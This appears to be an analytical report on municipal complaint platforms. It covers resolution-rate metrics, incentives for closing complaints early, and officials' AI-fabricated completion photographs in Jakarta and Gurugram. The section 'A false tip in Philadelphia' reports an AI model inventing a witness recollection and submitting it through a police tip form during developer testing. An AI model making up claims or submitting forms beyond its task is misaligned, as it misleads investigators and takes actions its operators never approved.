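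The city could build a fact check into the drafting tool, since asking officers to read more carefully is unlikely to be enough when false sentences can be as fluent as true ones. The software numbers every entry in the case record, gives the model only those entries and a list of current rules, and instructs it to attach an entry number to each factual sentence. An ordinary program then checks that the entry exists and that the dates and names match. The officer can't send the reply until every factual sentence without a valid entry number has been given one or deleted.

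| Sentence in the draft (invented) | What has to support it | If nothing does |
|---|---|---|
| "Officers visited on 3 June." | A log entry with that date and the officer's name | Ask the office, or delete it |
| "Pavement parking breaks city rules." | The rule itself, from a list the city's lawyers maintain | Delete it |
| "You can object until 17 June." | A date that the platform calculates, not the model | Insert the calculated date |
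| "The pavement is now clear." | A field re-inspection | Write "Officers reported that the pavement is clear" |

Matching numbers and dates is easy, but it can miss a wrong citation. A model could cite entry 4 for a site visit when entry 4 records a phone call on the same day. Someone still has to compare each sentence with the entry it cites, so the screen should show the two together.

This check won't catch a reply that misses the point, because every sentence in such a reply can still be supported. To catch one, the officer needs to list what the resident asked for before seeing the draft, then mark where the draft deals with each item. In the drain example, the list would read "find out why it keeps flooding", which the draft doesn't address.

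A reply also can't be more accurate than the record it is based on. A tool working from the Kalisari record, which included an AI-made photograph, could have written a letter saying the street had been cleared, and the record would have fully supported it even though nobody had cleared the street. This is why the wording in the table's last row is cautious. "Officers reported" at least shows the resident whose word the city is relying on and gives her a chance to correct it.

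A city could judge whether a drafting tool is worth having by asking someone to count the unsupported claims in random samples of replies written with and without it. The share of drafts that officers send unchanged is a less reliable measure, even though the software can log it, because it rises both when the drafts improve and when officers stop reading them.

### Complaints written with AI

Residents use the same kind of software to write to the city, and it helps some of them a lot. Researchers working with the NSW Ombudsman, which handles complaints about public bodies in New South Wales, built a prototype that helps people write clear, well-structured complaints. In their experiments, it helped people with English as a second language most. It also helped people who might otherwise lack the confidence to complain. Well-prepared complaints can also help public bodies find systemic problems,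 as Local Government Lawyer points out.

General-purpose chatbots are less reliable, and they can harm the people the prototype was meant to help. Ombudsman Western Australia's *AI in complaints* (2026) lists typical signs of their use, including very formal language, laws that don't clearly relate to the problem, and a leftover "[insert information]". Some people also use AI to reframe a complaint and challenge the agency's answer, so one complaint can turn into several rounds of letters. Barnet Council's *Using AI to help you with your complaint* warns that the software can hide a person's vulnerabilities and that genuine concerns sometimes get lost in the AI-assisted version.

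It is harder to establish whether AI has made complaints longer or more numerous. Hertfordshire County Council warns in *Using AI when you contact the council* that AI can make complaints too long or complicated, and Barnet may ask for a shorter version before it begins. The NSW Ombudsman, Paul Miller, said his office was noticing more complaints that appeared to be AI-drafted. According to *ICO issues guidance on AI-generated FOI requests* (Eichler, 2026), officials who handle freedom of information requests have also reported more AI-generated requests that misquote the law. These impressions are useful because they come from people who read such letters all day, but they aren't counts. An increase in AI-written complaints could mean that the total has risen, or that residents who would have complained anyway now use AI to write.

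A complaint platform could find out by tracking the median word count of complaints and the number of complaints per resident over several years. The effect on length is probably smaller on a service like JAKI, where a photograph and a location provide much of the information, than in formal letters to councils and ombudsmen.

Councils disagree about how to handle complaints written with AI. Barnet says that these may take longer to understand, which will delay its response beyond the published timetable. Bradford Council's *Guidance on using AI to write your complaint* promises to treat all complaints equally however people write them, and to get in touch if anything is unclear. Bradford's approach looks better. An officer can only guess that a complaint is AI-written, and formal, repetitive prose may also come from a careful writer working in a second language. Under Barnet's approach,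 the people who most need AI's help would wait longest. Officers can judge length and clarity directly. Ombudsman Western Australia similarly says that AI use doesn't matter if the agency can understand the problem. If it can't, staff can phone the resident and ask.

### A false tip in Philadelphia

Some submissions do not come from residents. On the night of 18 July 2026 an AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, filled in the form on a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. It claimed to recall "someone matching the description in the area" and asked the police to get in touch. Its developer, Anthropic, was having the model make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and nobody had set out to deceive the police, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*.

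The police system flagged the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. The police told CBS News in *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* that they had found no unauthorised access to their systems. Anthropic described the impact as minimal. But Rosenberg (2026) reported in *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* that Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip and another nine to notify the police, who called the delay unacceptable and later met the company. The police haven't explained why the tip went to spam, so it is unclear whether the filter detected a false tip or would also discard a vague but honest one.

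Anthropic had instructed the model never to log in or create accounts, but hadn't ruled out submitting forms. Requiring an account might therefore have stopped this tip, but it would also turn away witnesses who want to stay anonymous. That risk is smaller for a city collecting pothole reports, and requiring a photograph and location, as JAKI does, would at least make it harder to submit a false report by accident.

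## When a complaint counts as resolved

Jakarta recorded 97.8% of its 2025 complaints as resolved. How good that is depends on what an office has to do before it can mark a complaint resolved. In some systems, sending a reply or passing the case to another office may be enough. A stricter city would count only finished work, and a very strict one would wait until the resident confirmed that the problem was gone.

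### Five rates from one month of complaints

Suppose a city receives 1,000 complaints in a month (all figures here are invented). Crews do the work in 700 cases. In another 150, the first office passes the complaint to a different office or sends it for budget approval, and 100 residents get only an explanation. Nobody acts on or answers the last 50. The city then asks the 700 residents whose jobs are finished whether the problem is gone; 420 say yes, 40 say no and 240 don't answer.

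| Meaning of "resolved" | Complaints that count | Resolution rate |
|---|---|---|
| The city sent a reply | 950 of 1,000 | 95% |
| An office did the work or passed the case on | 850 of 1,000 | 85% |
| An office did the work | 700 of 1,000 | 70% |
| The resident confirmed it | 420 of 1,000 | 42% |
| The resident confirmed it, counting only residents who answered | 420 of 460 | 91% |

The rate in the last row is nearly as high as in the first, although the test looks strict. It leaves out the 240 residents who didn't answer and the 300 whose problem nobody worked on. If a city advertised that "91% of residents confirm that we fixed the problem", the claim would be true only of the 460 people who remain.

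Dropping complaints from the total has a similar effect. *Pengelolaan Pengaduan di Lingkungan Pemerintah Provinsi Daerah Khusus Ibukota Jakarta* (Pemerintah Provinsi DKI Jakarta, 2024), the governor's regulation on complaints, allows officers to ask a resident for missing information. If she doesn't supply it within 10 working days, the complaint is not processed further. If the city stopped counting 20 of the 50 untouched complaints in the example for this reason, the first rate would rise from 95% to 97%.

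Under the same regulation, officials following up an ordinary complaint decide on the steps and carry them out, coordinate with other agencies, tell the resident the result and report to the official in charge. An office could do all of this while the pavement outside the market stayed blocked. The regulation's deadline of 14 working days applies only to the first response. Jakarta has a separate decree with criteria for a finished job, so its standard for closure is higher than the regulation alone would suggest.

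Even when an office has done the work, it is unclear whether a complaint counts as resolved if the problem comes back. A filled pothole usually stays filled for a while, but drivers who move their cars after a warning may be back the next morning. For parking, rubbish and street trading, a city could count a complaint as resolved only if nobody reports the same spot again within, say, two weeks. The platform would then have to keep repeat reports instead of discarding them as duplicates.

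Asking the resident is also unreliable. Someone who reported a pothole on the way to work may not know whether the crew came. Another resident may refuse to confirm that her complaint is resolved until the city demolishes a neighbour's legal wall. The 42% in the table is therefore too low an estimate of the share of problems the city fixed, and the 95% is far too high.

### How a deadline rewards early closing

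A complaint may be due within 24 hours when the crew can't come until the day after. If the officer leaves it open, the system is certain to record it as late. If she closes it before the work is done, the system records it as on time, and she gets into trouble only if somebody checks.

The resident can complain again, but if the platform treats this as a new complaint, the deadline restarts and the office's figures improve. Suppose an office receives 100 complaints, fixes 90 and closes the other ten without doing anything. The ten residents complain again, and the office closes those complaints too. It can now report that it resolved 110 complaints out of 110, or 100%. An office that fixed the same 90 problems and left the other ten complaints open would report 90%.

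In Deccan Chronicle's *Civic Officials Close Complaints Without Resolution*, residents of Hyderabad, in southern India, allege that two municipal corporations close complaints without resolving them, reportedly within 24 hours, to meet deadlines and keep the records in order. One complainant asked for a tea stall to be removed from a footpath, and officials allegedly closed the complaint without acting. Another said the app showed his complaint as resolved while a man was still dumping sand and gravel on the road and running a business there.

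One closing remark was "Resolved by Officer". Another included "submitted for sanction", which presumably means the job was waiting for approval. If so, the office counted the case as closed because it had passed it on.

To explain the delays, the Greater Hyderabad Municipal Corporation said that complaints with legal constraints remain pending, that it has to follow court orders and serve notices, and that some people expect a demolition within minutes of complaining. The other corporation, Cyberabad, pointed to rubbish on private land whose ownership is in dispute. These are good reasons for leaving a complaint open for months, but they don't explain why the app would show it as resolved.

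Residents of Pune, in western India, made similar allegations to Bhagat in *Pune* (2026). They said the city's PMC Care platform often marked complaints made through X as resolved when nobody had done anything. They received a ticket number straight away and a closure message within a few days, but the tracking link led only to instructions for filing a complaint. Rahul Jagtap, head of the corporation's IT department, replied that staff don't close complaints intentionally. He said some staff had been moved to census work, so colleagues may have closed complaints without adequate checks. He added that complaints from X couldn't be tracked because they don't come with a phone number, and he promised changes.

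Neither article measures how often this happens. Both rely on residents who were unhappy enough to talk to a reporter, and the share of false closures in either city could be small or large. But the two accounts agree on which complaints go wrong. In Hyderabad, crews did clear rubbish and debris, while complaints about illegal building and advertising went unattended. One Pune resident said the city often dealt with potholes and street lights and even phoned afterwards, but closed complaints about encroachments and footpaths without satisfactory action. A crew can fill a pothole in an afternoon. Removing a stall means confronting its owner, perhaps in court, and a short deadline for that kind of job leaves an office with little choice except to be late or to close early. (Hyderabad's residents also listed broken street lights and dirty public toilets among the neglected problems, so the pattern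 isn't perfect.)

### Does Jakarta still pay officials for following up complaints?

Jakarta linked officials' pay to complaints in 2018, when it began using its complaint system, CRM, to calculate their performance allowance. In 2019 it based the allowance on the results of complaint follow-up, according to the Jakarta Provincial Government's history of the system.

The details are in a governor's regulation, Pemerintah Provinsi DKI Jakarta's *Tambahan Penghasilan Pegawai* (2020), which replaced the old allowance with a new monthly one. For middle managers, whom the regulation calls administrators and supervisors, the score has three parts:

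score = 50% quarterly performance + 30% logged work activities + 20% complaint follow-up

The city multiplies the full allowance by this score and then subtracts any deductions. The complaint part is a monthly percentage from the complaint system, and the city has to calculate it by the eighth of the next month. The regulation doesn't specify how an office earns that percentage, so it is unclear whether a late repair counts for less than a prompt one. A false closure that nobody detects probably counts in full, since the calculation uses what the system has recorded.

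Ordinary staff are not scored on complaints. Their score is 60% quarterly performance and 40% logged activities. But the supervisor who approves those activities has an allowance that depends partly on complaints. A supervisor who wants a complaint closed by the end of the month therefore has some power over the income of the person who would close it.

An amendment on 30 December 2022, Pemerintah Provinsi DKI Jakarta's *Perubahan Kedua atas Peraturan Gubernur Nomor 19 Tahun 2020* (2022), kept complaint follow-up in the managers' score and extended it to civil servants who lead groups and subgroups. It did not change the article with the 20% weight, although an earlier amendment in 2020 may have changed the figure.

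By 2026 the city planned to replace the whole regulation. Its list of forthcoming rules, Pemerintah Provinsi DKI Jakarta's *Perubahan atas Keputusan Sekretaris Daerah Nomor 203 Tahun 2025* (2026), includes a new regulation that would change how performance assessment determines civil servants' allowances. The city had already listed the same replacement in 2025. The 2026 list schedules it for the third quarter, so the link was very probably still in force when the AI-made photograph from Kalisari passed verification that spring. Whether it still applies in October depends on whether the city kept to its timetable and what the new regulation contains.

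To estimate the strength of the incentive, suppose a manager's office receives 50 complaints in a month and leaves one open. If the complaint score is simply the share resolved, it falls to 98%, and the manager loses 2% of the 20% of the allowance tied to that score, or 0.4% of the whole allowance. The 2022 schedule lists Rp 26.19 million a month for the head of a subsection in one of the secretariat's bureaus, who would therefore lose about Rp 105,000. With ten complaints open, the loss would be ten times as large.

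Even the lightest penalty for misconduct, a verbal reprimand, costs 20% of one month's net allowance, roughly 50 times as much as one open complaint. A false closure would therefore benefit this manager financially only if the chance of a reprimand were below about one in 50. It could easily be that low, because close to 700 closures a day reach the verifiers. The reprimand might also go to the worker who submitted the evidence, while the manager kept the better score.

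Pay is only one source of pressure. In an earlier rule on CRM, Pemerintah Provinsi DKI Jakarta made the regional secretary's assistants responsible for monitoring whether each agency finished its complaints on time. Santo (2026), in *Implementasi Sistem dan Penguatan JAKI di Lingkungan Jakarta Smart City*, blames the Kalisari case partly on performance indicators that count closed reports and ignore the quality of the work, along with heavy workloads and weak checks on evidence. This is plausible and consistent with the pay rules. But Santo used official documents, press coverage and academic literature and didn't interview the officials involved, so the study can't show why the worker submitted the picture. The worker may have wanted to please a supervisor or avoid an argument with drivers.

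### Beijing's three measures

Beijing ranks its districts on response, resolution and satisfaction. This should give offices less reason to close complaints early than a ranking based only on closure rate. An office that sends a polite message and repairs nothing can still do well on response, but an annoyed resident will lower its satisfaction score. The satisfaction score is a useful check only if someone outside the office asks the resident, because an office that collects its own ratings can choose whom to ask.

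Satisfaction scores create different temptations. An office might ask a resident for a good rating as a favour, give priority to people who complain often and loudly, or spend money on a demand it ought to refuse. Under Beijing's rule that the first unit to receive a case is responsible for it, an office's score can also suffer because of a problem it has no power to fix.

Rankings can also mislead when districts receive different kinds of complaints. In a hypothetical example, two districts each resolve 90% of their rubbish complaints and 40% of their building disputes. The first gets 900 rubbish complaints and 100 building disputes, so it resolves 850 out of 1,000, or 85%. The second gets 500 of each and resolves 650, or 65%. The second district would rank lower only because it gets more building disputes, and its officials could catch up most quickly by closing those disputes early. Comparing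 districts within each category would avoid this.

In an office with 50 complaints a month, one drain that is hard to fix can lower the score from 100% to 98%, which may move the office down many places in a ranking where nearly everyone reports more than 97%. Because rankings are relative, honest offices also fall behind when others close complaints early, even if their own work hasn't changed.

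### Why cities still need targets

Scrapping targets would remove the reward for closing complaints early, but it would also remove one of the few pressures on an office to deal with dull or difficult complaints at all. A broken street lamp causes problems for residents but almost none for the officer responsible for it, who always has something more urgent to do. Hong Kong, for example, applies pressure by giving departments seven days to decide whether to take up a district issue.

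A resident who has a target date also knows when to object. Without one, she can't tell whether the office is slow or has forgotten her complaint. Managers have the same problem, because they can't see which open complaints are overdue until somebody has decided how long each kind of job should take.

Jakarta handled complaints faster after it tied pay to complaint handling, but this is weak evidence that targets work, for the same reasons that it is weak evidence that routing software works.

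Santo recommends keeping performance indicators but adding measures of the evidence's authenticity, the solution's quality and residents' satisfaction. A city could also set different deadlines for different jobs, such as a day for clearing a heap of rubbish and several months for dealing with an illegal building. It should track the age of its oldest open complaints too, because once a complaint has missed its deadline, finishing it tomorrow or next year has the same effect on the on-time rate. An office that cares only about that rate will work on newer complaints first.

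### Letting an office admit that the work isn't done

Many early closures would be unnecessary if the system had an honest alternative. An officer in Hyderabad with a case in court needs something to select other than "resolved". A city could offer these statuses:

| Status | When an office may use it | What the resident receives | How it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work reported | Staff have submitted completion evidence | A question: is the problem gone? | Provisionally resolved |
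| Confirmed | The resident agrees, or an inspector has checked | A final message | Resolved |
| Not yet done | The job needs parts, money or another office | The reason and a new date | Open, and late if the new date passes |
| Cannot be done | The city has no power to act, or a court has stopped it | The reason and a way to challenge it | Separately, as neither resolved nor late |

Jakarta's EWS mark for long jobs is already similar to a "not yet done" status. But offices can abuse even honest statuses. If marking a complaint "cannot be done" doesn't hurt an office's score, the office will be tempted to do it for any awkward complaint. Someone outside the office should approve each use, and the city should publish how often each office uses the status. If one urban village declares 5% of its parking complaints impossible and a neighbouring one declares 40%, someone should ask the second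 office to explain its higher rate.

### Making a false closure cost more than a late repair

A second remedy is to let residents reopen a complaint and to count the reopening against the office. The complaint should keep its original date, so that the office gains no time by closing it early. Jakarta has some experience with reopening from its earlier app, Qlue.

An office benefits from closing a complaint early when p × R is smaller than L, where L is the penalty for a late complaint, R is the penalty for a reopened one, and p is the chance that a resident reopens a falsely closed complaint. If half of residents would reopen the complaint, R has to be more than twice L to remove the benefit. If only one in ten would, because most were passing through or have given up, R has to be more than ten times L. A penalty that large would be harsh on an office that made an honest mistake, and staff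 would start arguing with residents over every reopening. Raising p is better, for example by sending each resident a message with a button that reopens the complaint.

The city also needs to limit reopening, because some people will never accept an answer. After a second reopening, it could send an inspector whose decision is final.

### Asking before closing

Under the strictest remedy, staff cannot close a complaint until someone has asked the resident for feedback. Pune has tried to introduce this rule twice. According to Bhagat, an additional municipal commissioner told officials nearly two years earlier not to close complaints without the complainant's feedback. A later commissioner in the same post ordered the call centre to phone complainants, record their feedback before closing complaints and tell them if the work needed more time. But in June 2026 one resident said she had complained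 several times and never received a call.

The order may have failed because complaints from X arrive without a phone number, so the call centre can't phone the people who made them. A platform could instead keep every complaint open until the record contains an answer or a set number of attempts to get one, and it could ask people on X by replying to their post. Software can enforce this rule even when staff are away on census work, though someone still has to make the calls.

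Jakarta could afford to phone everyone who complains, but assuming three minutes a call, 20,857 complaints a month would take about 1,040 hours, or roughly seven full-time staff. An automatic message in the app could replace most of these calls, leaving the phone for people who complained by email or in person. In 2026 the city added feedback for complaints without a geotag, which should make this easier.

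The rule has to allow for the many people who won't reply. If silence kept complaints open, offices would collect thousands of finished jobs they could never close. But counting silence as agreement would benefit offices when fewer people received the question. The city can avoid both problems by leaving these complaints at "work reported" and publishing their number separately. Inspectors could also use the complaints as a list of places to visit.

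## Fabricated photographs of completed work

Asking for a photograph should make it harder to close a complaint before the work is done, because an officer who hasn't done the job shouldn't have a picture of it finished. AI image tools have weakened that safeguard. In 2026, Jakarta and Gurugram, a city just outside Delhi, each confirmed that staff had submitted a fabricated picture as evidence of completed work. Officials in Kolkata and in Ceres, California, used altered or doubtful clean-up pictures as publicity. That is a different problem, but it helps show what can be concluded from a fake picture.

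### The parked cars in Kalisari

The Jakarta complaint was about cars parked on Jalan Damai, a street in the Kalisari urban village in the east of the city. According to The Jakarta Post, the resident, who posts on Threads as @seinsh, had already spoken to the owners and gone to the neighbourhood and urban village authorities. The cars stayed, so he sent a report through JAKI. Santo dates the report to 31 March 2026 and its closure to 4 April.

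The city's reply contained two nearly identical pictures. In the first, a maintenance worker stands beside a row of parked cars. In the second, the cars are gone. The Jakarta Post pointed out that a motorcyclist in the distance has the same posture and position in both, although getting several drivers to move their cars would take much longer than a motorcycle takes to pass. The cars were still there, so the resident had reason to doubt the second picture. He posted both on Threads, and by Monday 6 April the governor was answering questions about them.

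The worker belonged to the PPSU, the crews that maintain public infrastructure for the urban villages. Parking isn't normally their job. The head of Kalisari said her staff usually dealt with it alongside the municipal police. But JPNN reported in *Lurah Kalisari Minta Maaf dan Sanksi Petugas yang Unggah Laporan Warga* that when the urban village forwards a parking report to the local transport office, the office sometimes sends it back, and the maintenance crew then gets it. The lock in CRM doesn't prevent this if the transport office hasn't yet confirmed the job. She didn't say whether this complaint had been sent back. If it had, the worker received a job that the responsible office had declined and that he presumably had no power to finish.

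On 6 April the head of Kalisari apologised and gave the worker a first warning letter. According to VOI's *Lurah Kalisari Apologizes for JAKI Response Using AI Photo*, she also admitted that the street was still not clear and that some of the vehicles there were damaged. She planned a meeting with vehicle owners and repair workshops. East Jakarta's transport chief sent officers to look and said the vehicles could be towed once their owners were identified. The need to identify owners first may be why the job had been difficult.

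The same day, Budi Awaluddin, the head of the communications agency, announced that the Government Affairs Bureau had admitted an error in validating the follow-up. According to VOI's *Complaint of Illegal Parking Leads to Alleged AI* (2026), he announced a written warning to the Kalisari office and help for the bureau in identifying suspicious pictures, in addition to the ban on AI in completion evidence and the new entry that would send the complaint to the Transport Agency. Of these measures, only the new entry could get the cars moved, and it is unclear whether anyone ever moved them.

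### From a warning letter to six sanctions

At first only the worker was punished. The district head said that maintenance workers belong to the urban village, so its head would decide any penalty. The urban village head, who disciplined the worker, had an appointment at the Inspectorate that morning, as Jawa Pos reported in *Buntut PPSU Gunakan AI saat Tindak Lanjut Laporan di JAKI* (2026), so she was also under examination over the picture.

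Governor Pramono Anung didn't accept that the worker was the main culprit. On 7 April he said the worker had surely not manipulated the picture and asked his staff to find whoever had made and uploaded it, according to Jawa Pos' *Gubernur Pramono Minta Pembuat foto AI di JAKI Dicari!* (2026). Meanwhile, the mayor of East Jakarta was suspending the head of Kalisari until the Inspectorate had a result.

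The same day, the Inspectorate recommended removing the head of Kalisari from her post, according to VOI's *The aftermath of the case of manipulating the response to complaints*. It also recommended disciplinary action and coaching for two of her section heads, one responsible for government and the other for the economy and development. Three maintenance workers who were involved would face sanctions under their contracts.

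The three workers kept their jobs. Each had received a first warning letter before the governor met them on 15 April and told them this was their last chance, according to Inilah's *Petugas PPSU yang Unggah Foto AI Kembali Bekerja, Pramono* (2026). He said he had relieved their three superiors of their duties. The head of Kalisari lost the post and had to go for training, but remained in the civil service. The governor explained in VOI's *Pramono* that he didn't want to end anyone's career.

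The punishment fell mainly on the people who supervised the work, and there is a good case for that. Superiors assign jobs and decide how to react when a worker reports that he can't do one. Suciati reported that the governor said on 6 April that it was "better to admit if something is unfinished". But three days later he promised to dismiss on the spot any worker who faked a follow-up again. The threat may deter some fakes, but it doesn't help a worker who has to choose between leaving a parking complaint open, which could lower his superiors' scores, and falsely claiming to have dealt with it.

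### What the Inspectorate disclosed

The Inspectorate doesn't appear to have published a report. Its findings are known from a statement by its head, Dhany Sukma. He said his staff had followed the government's internal audit standards, according to ERA.id's *Lurah Kalisari Dinonaktifkan Imbas Petugas Manipulasi Laporan JAKI Pakai AI*. The statement gives the sanctions and the number of workers involved, but not who made the picture, what each of the three workers did or why the verifier approved the closure.

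HeadTopics' *Lurah Kalisari Dinonaktifkan Akibat Dugaan Manipulasi Aduan Warga Menggunakan AI* reports that the Inspectorate found vehicles missing from the pictures and changes to the worker's "attributes", presumably his uniform or equipment. This is a weak source, a summary on a site that collects other outlets' news. The missing vehicles fit what the resident posted. The changed attributes might explain why the governor doubted that the worker had made the picture himself, but this is a guess.

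The examination was also quick. The governor announced it on Monday, and the Inspectorate declared it finished on Tuesday. A day or two is enough to question the staff of one urban village, but probably not to thoroughly check the complaints it had closed earlier.

The governor had told the Inspectorate to investigate the Kalisari office and East Jakarta's communications sub-department, according to VOI's *JAKI Case Leads to Long-term, Pramono Requests Lurah to be Investigated*. But the Government Affairs Bureau had given the final approval. It had admitted its error, yet all six people on the published sanctions list worked in Kalisari. The bureau may have dealt with its own staff privately, and a verifier who misses a convincing fake is also much less at fault than the person who submitted it. Even so, the city has told residents who in Kalisari lost a post but almost nothing about how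 the picture passed the final check.

### Was it the first time?

On 6 April Budi said that nobody had found an AI-made picture in follow-up evidence before. On 9 April the governor said that the Kalisari case was not the first and that the same person was responsible for the earlier ones. Okezone (2026) reports that he blamed poor control by the head of Kalisari and her two section heads, who had left everything to the maintenance workers.

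Both statements could be true. The Inspectorate finished its work between the two dates, so the governor may have known something that Budi didn't. They may also have been talking about different things. Okezone describes the earlier incidents as replies that didn't match conditions on site, and the worker could have written such a reply without AI, for example by saying that a street was clear when it wasn't.

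Either way, Budi's statement offers little reassurance. If the earlier false replies led to closures, the bureau presumably approved those too, and the error it admitted was one of several. The city hasn't said how many earlier cases there were, when they happened or whether it reopened the complaints. Some residents may still be waiting for work that the system records as done.

It is also unclear how much credit the city deserves for the discovery. The public record starts with the resident's post. On 9 April Budi told VOI that his agency had "also found" the manipulation, but he gave no date. Two days earlier he had thanked residents for keeping watch on the service and published a WhatsApp number for reporting suspected fakes, according to Surapati.

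### A rubbish heap in Gurugram

Residents of Gurugram complained about a mound of rubbish on temple land near the village of Kherki Daula, and the municipal corporation gave the job to an assistant sanitary inspector. On 7 April, he uploaded a picture of a spotless, evenly paved site to the complaints portal. Nobody had cleared the rubbish. The Indian Express, which saw the complaint records, reported that he admitted the forgery at a hearing on 1 July and that the corporation dismissed him the same day. He was a contract worker supplied by a state agency, and the corporation asked the agency to formally end his deployment.

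The dismissal order is blunter than anything Jakarta published. It accuses him of editing the original photographs with AI tools to obtain closure "without carrying out the actual field work". The newspaper's account, including its quotations from the order, does not explain how the corporation discovered the fake. The residents who had complained may have objected, since they could see the heap, or a supervisor may have visited. The corporation dismissed a colleague on the same day for faking his location records, after a field inspection found him absent. The newspaper mentions no such inspection for the rubbish heap.

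The 85 days between the upload and the dismissal are therefore hard to interpret. The fake may have gone unnoticed for most of that time, or the corporation may have spotted it within a week and spent the rest on a hearing. The newspaper doesn't mention a verifier either, so it is unclear whether someone else approved the closure or the inspector's report was enough to close the complaint.

### Publicity pictures in Kolkata and Ceres

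In June the Kolkata Municipal Corporation posted before-and-after pictures from a cleanliness drive on social media. Users found an AI watermark on a picture of a cleaned pond, and in other posts they found postcodes that didn't match the places named. On 20 June the corporation deleted the pond picture, posted a new one and apologised for an "inadvertent digital error". It insisted that workers had cleaned the pond, but it didn't explain why it had used an AI-made image.

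The Telegraph Online then sent reporters to four places with suspicious pictures. They went on 23 June.

| Place | Date of the post | What reporters found on 23 June |
|---|---|---|
| Road by Chittaranjan Hospital | 20 June | Rubbish still lying about |
| Adi Ganga, a waterway, near a metro station | 16 June | Workers in boats still cleaning it |
| Pond near Pulin Khatick Road (AI watermark) | 17 June, later deleted | Clean |
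| Babar Ghat, steps down to the water (wrong postcode) | 16 June | Comparatively clean |

Two of the four places were clean or nearly clean, and work was under way at a third. A fabricated picture therefore doesn't prove that nobody did the work, and a city that finds one still has to send someone to check. But the visits took place three to seven days after the posts, and the corporation had faced a public scandal in between, so it could have cleaned the pond and the steps after users complained. The rubbish by the hospital could also have been new. A wrong postcode raises doubt about where someone took a picture but isn't evidence that AI made it.

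In Ceres, the mayor and a council member disagreed about how much editing is too much. Mayor Javier Lopez posted a before-and-after picture of a bin enclosure behind a vacant pharmacy. Council member Cerina Otero visited the site and found a mess and a notice on the wall that wasn't in the picture. Both agreed that city staff had removed some large items. In CBS News' *Ceres mayor faces backlash over AI-enhanced cleanup photo*, Lopez said he had only lightened the picture, which made the concrete look power-washed, and had left an AI label on the post. The label disclosed the use of AI, but residents couldn't tell from it which parts of the scene were real.

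As far as the reports show, neither city used these pictures to close a complaint, so they are not false closures. They also do less harm, because a resident who doubts a publicity post loses some trust in the city but does not have to start a complaint again, as happens when staff falsely close one.

### Who made, approved and found the pictures

| | Kalisari | Gurugram | Kolkata | Ceres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
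| Purpose | Closing a complaint | Closing a complaint | Publicity | Publicity |
| Who made the picture | Not disclosed; three workers involved | The inspector given the job | Not disclosed | The mayor |
| Who approved it | Government Affairs Bureau | Not reported | Not reported | The mayor posted it himself |
| Who found the problem | The resident who complained | Not reported | Social media users | Residents and a council member |
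| Sanctions | Warnings for three workers; three superiors lost their posts | Dismissal | None reported | None reported |

People outside the responsible office exposed the problem in three of the four cases. A picture that a resident posts online becomes news, but nobody writes an article when a verifier rejects a fake and sends the job back. The table can't include the fakes that officials caught quietly, so it doesn't show that internal checks never work.

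In both Kalisari and Ceres, someone compared the photograph with the site. The Kalisari resident had already complained about the street several times, so he was unlikely to accept the photograph without checking.

The two cities punished similar conduct differently. Gurugram dismissed a contract worker, and the newspaper mentions no penalty for anyone above him. Jakarta kept its contract workers and removed their superiors. Jakarta's approach seems more likely to prevent a repeat, because a new inspector in Gurugram will face the same portal and possibly the same supervisors. But Jakarta gave all three workers the same first warning, presumably including the one who, according to the governor, had done it before.

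### Why did it happen?

Santo offers the fullest explanation of the Kalisari case, in the April 2026 issue of the *Musamus Journal of Public Administration*. Santo treats the case as a failure of the organisation more than of one person, and attributes it to targets, workload, weak verification and the lack of a rule about AI. The evidence for these causes is uneven, and all of it comes from documents and press reports.

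Weak verification is the best-supported explanation, since the bureau admitted its error. Santo describes a complaint as finished once an officer has replied and uploaded evidence, but this omits the bureau's approval, a final check that the photograph passed. Adding another reviewer to look at the same photograph may therefore achieve little.

The lack of a specific rule on AI is an unconvincing explanation for the fabricated photographs. The city's announcement of a ban after the scandal suggests that it had no such rule beforehand, but Santo notes that a 2009 law already required public servants to be honest, and a person who submits a picture of an empty street knows whether the street is really empty.

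Targets are a plausible cause because they are linked to managers' pay, but nobody has published an account from the workers. In Jawa Pos' *Oknum Petugas Pakai Foto AI untuk Laporan JAKI*, city council member Kevin Wu instead blamed a culture of *asal bapak senang*, roughly "as long as the boss is happy". A worker might fake a picture to please a superior even without a formal target.

The evidence on workload is the weakest. Santo cites general research in which field staff in cities handle dozens of reports a day, but gives no figure for Kalisari. If all 20,857 of Jakarta's monthly complaints went in equal shares to its 267 urban villages, each would receive about 78, or two to three a day. Kalisari may have had far more than average, and its crews have other work. Still, the city's figures are not evidence that complaints alone would overwhelm a typical urban village.

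Some of the study's facts are also doubtful. In its chronology, a council committee received the resident's findings, had them independently verified and revealed the case at a press conference on 7 April. But the governor, the communications agency and the head of Kalisari had all spoken publicly about it on 6 April. Wu, who sits on that committee, still said that day that it would be regrettable *if* the allegation was true. The study also describes a "311 AI Assistant" that gave wrong answers in New York in 2023, which is probably the MyCity chatbot under another name.

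Santo also reports a significant loss of public trust, but cites no survey or usage figures. The governor claimed the opposite on 9 April, saying the number of reports through JAKI had not fallen. His evidence is also weak, because it covers only a few days and people may keep using a service they distrust if they have no other way to get a drain cleared.

The governor's remark about a repeat offender suggests a better test of Santo's argument. Every urban village in Jakarta works under the same targets and sends its closures to the same bureau. If those conditions were the main cause, fabricated evidence should appear in many urban villages, and more often in the busiest ones. If it appeared almost entirely in Kalisari, the worker and the local supervisors would be a better explanation, although weak verification would still explain why it continued. The city could test this by checking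 old closures in every urban village, but it hasn't published such a check.

### Known cases don't give a rate

One known AI-made picture against the 62,571 complaints that Jakarta received from January to March would be about 0.0016%. The figure is meaningless, because the number of known cases depends on two unknowns:

known cases = fabricated pictures × share of them that somebody discovers

The number of fabricated photographs a city knows about doesn't show how many there are. Suppose it knows of five (all figures here are invented). If people discover half of all fakes, there were ten. If they discover one in a hundred, there were 500. A rise to 20 known cases the next year could mean that staff were faking more photographs or that residents were looking more carefully. Jakarta's residents probably did look more carefully after the publicity in April.

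The share of fakes discovered is also likely to vary with the type of complaint. Residents notice when cars are still on their street, but few people would notice an uncleared drain behind a warehouse. Known cases will therefore tend to come from places where residents are watching. Fake pictures are also only one kind of false closure. In Hyderabad, officials allegedly closed complaints with nothing more than a remark. To estimate how common either kind is, a city has to visit places where nobody has questioned the closure.

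## Checking photographs and location records

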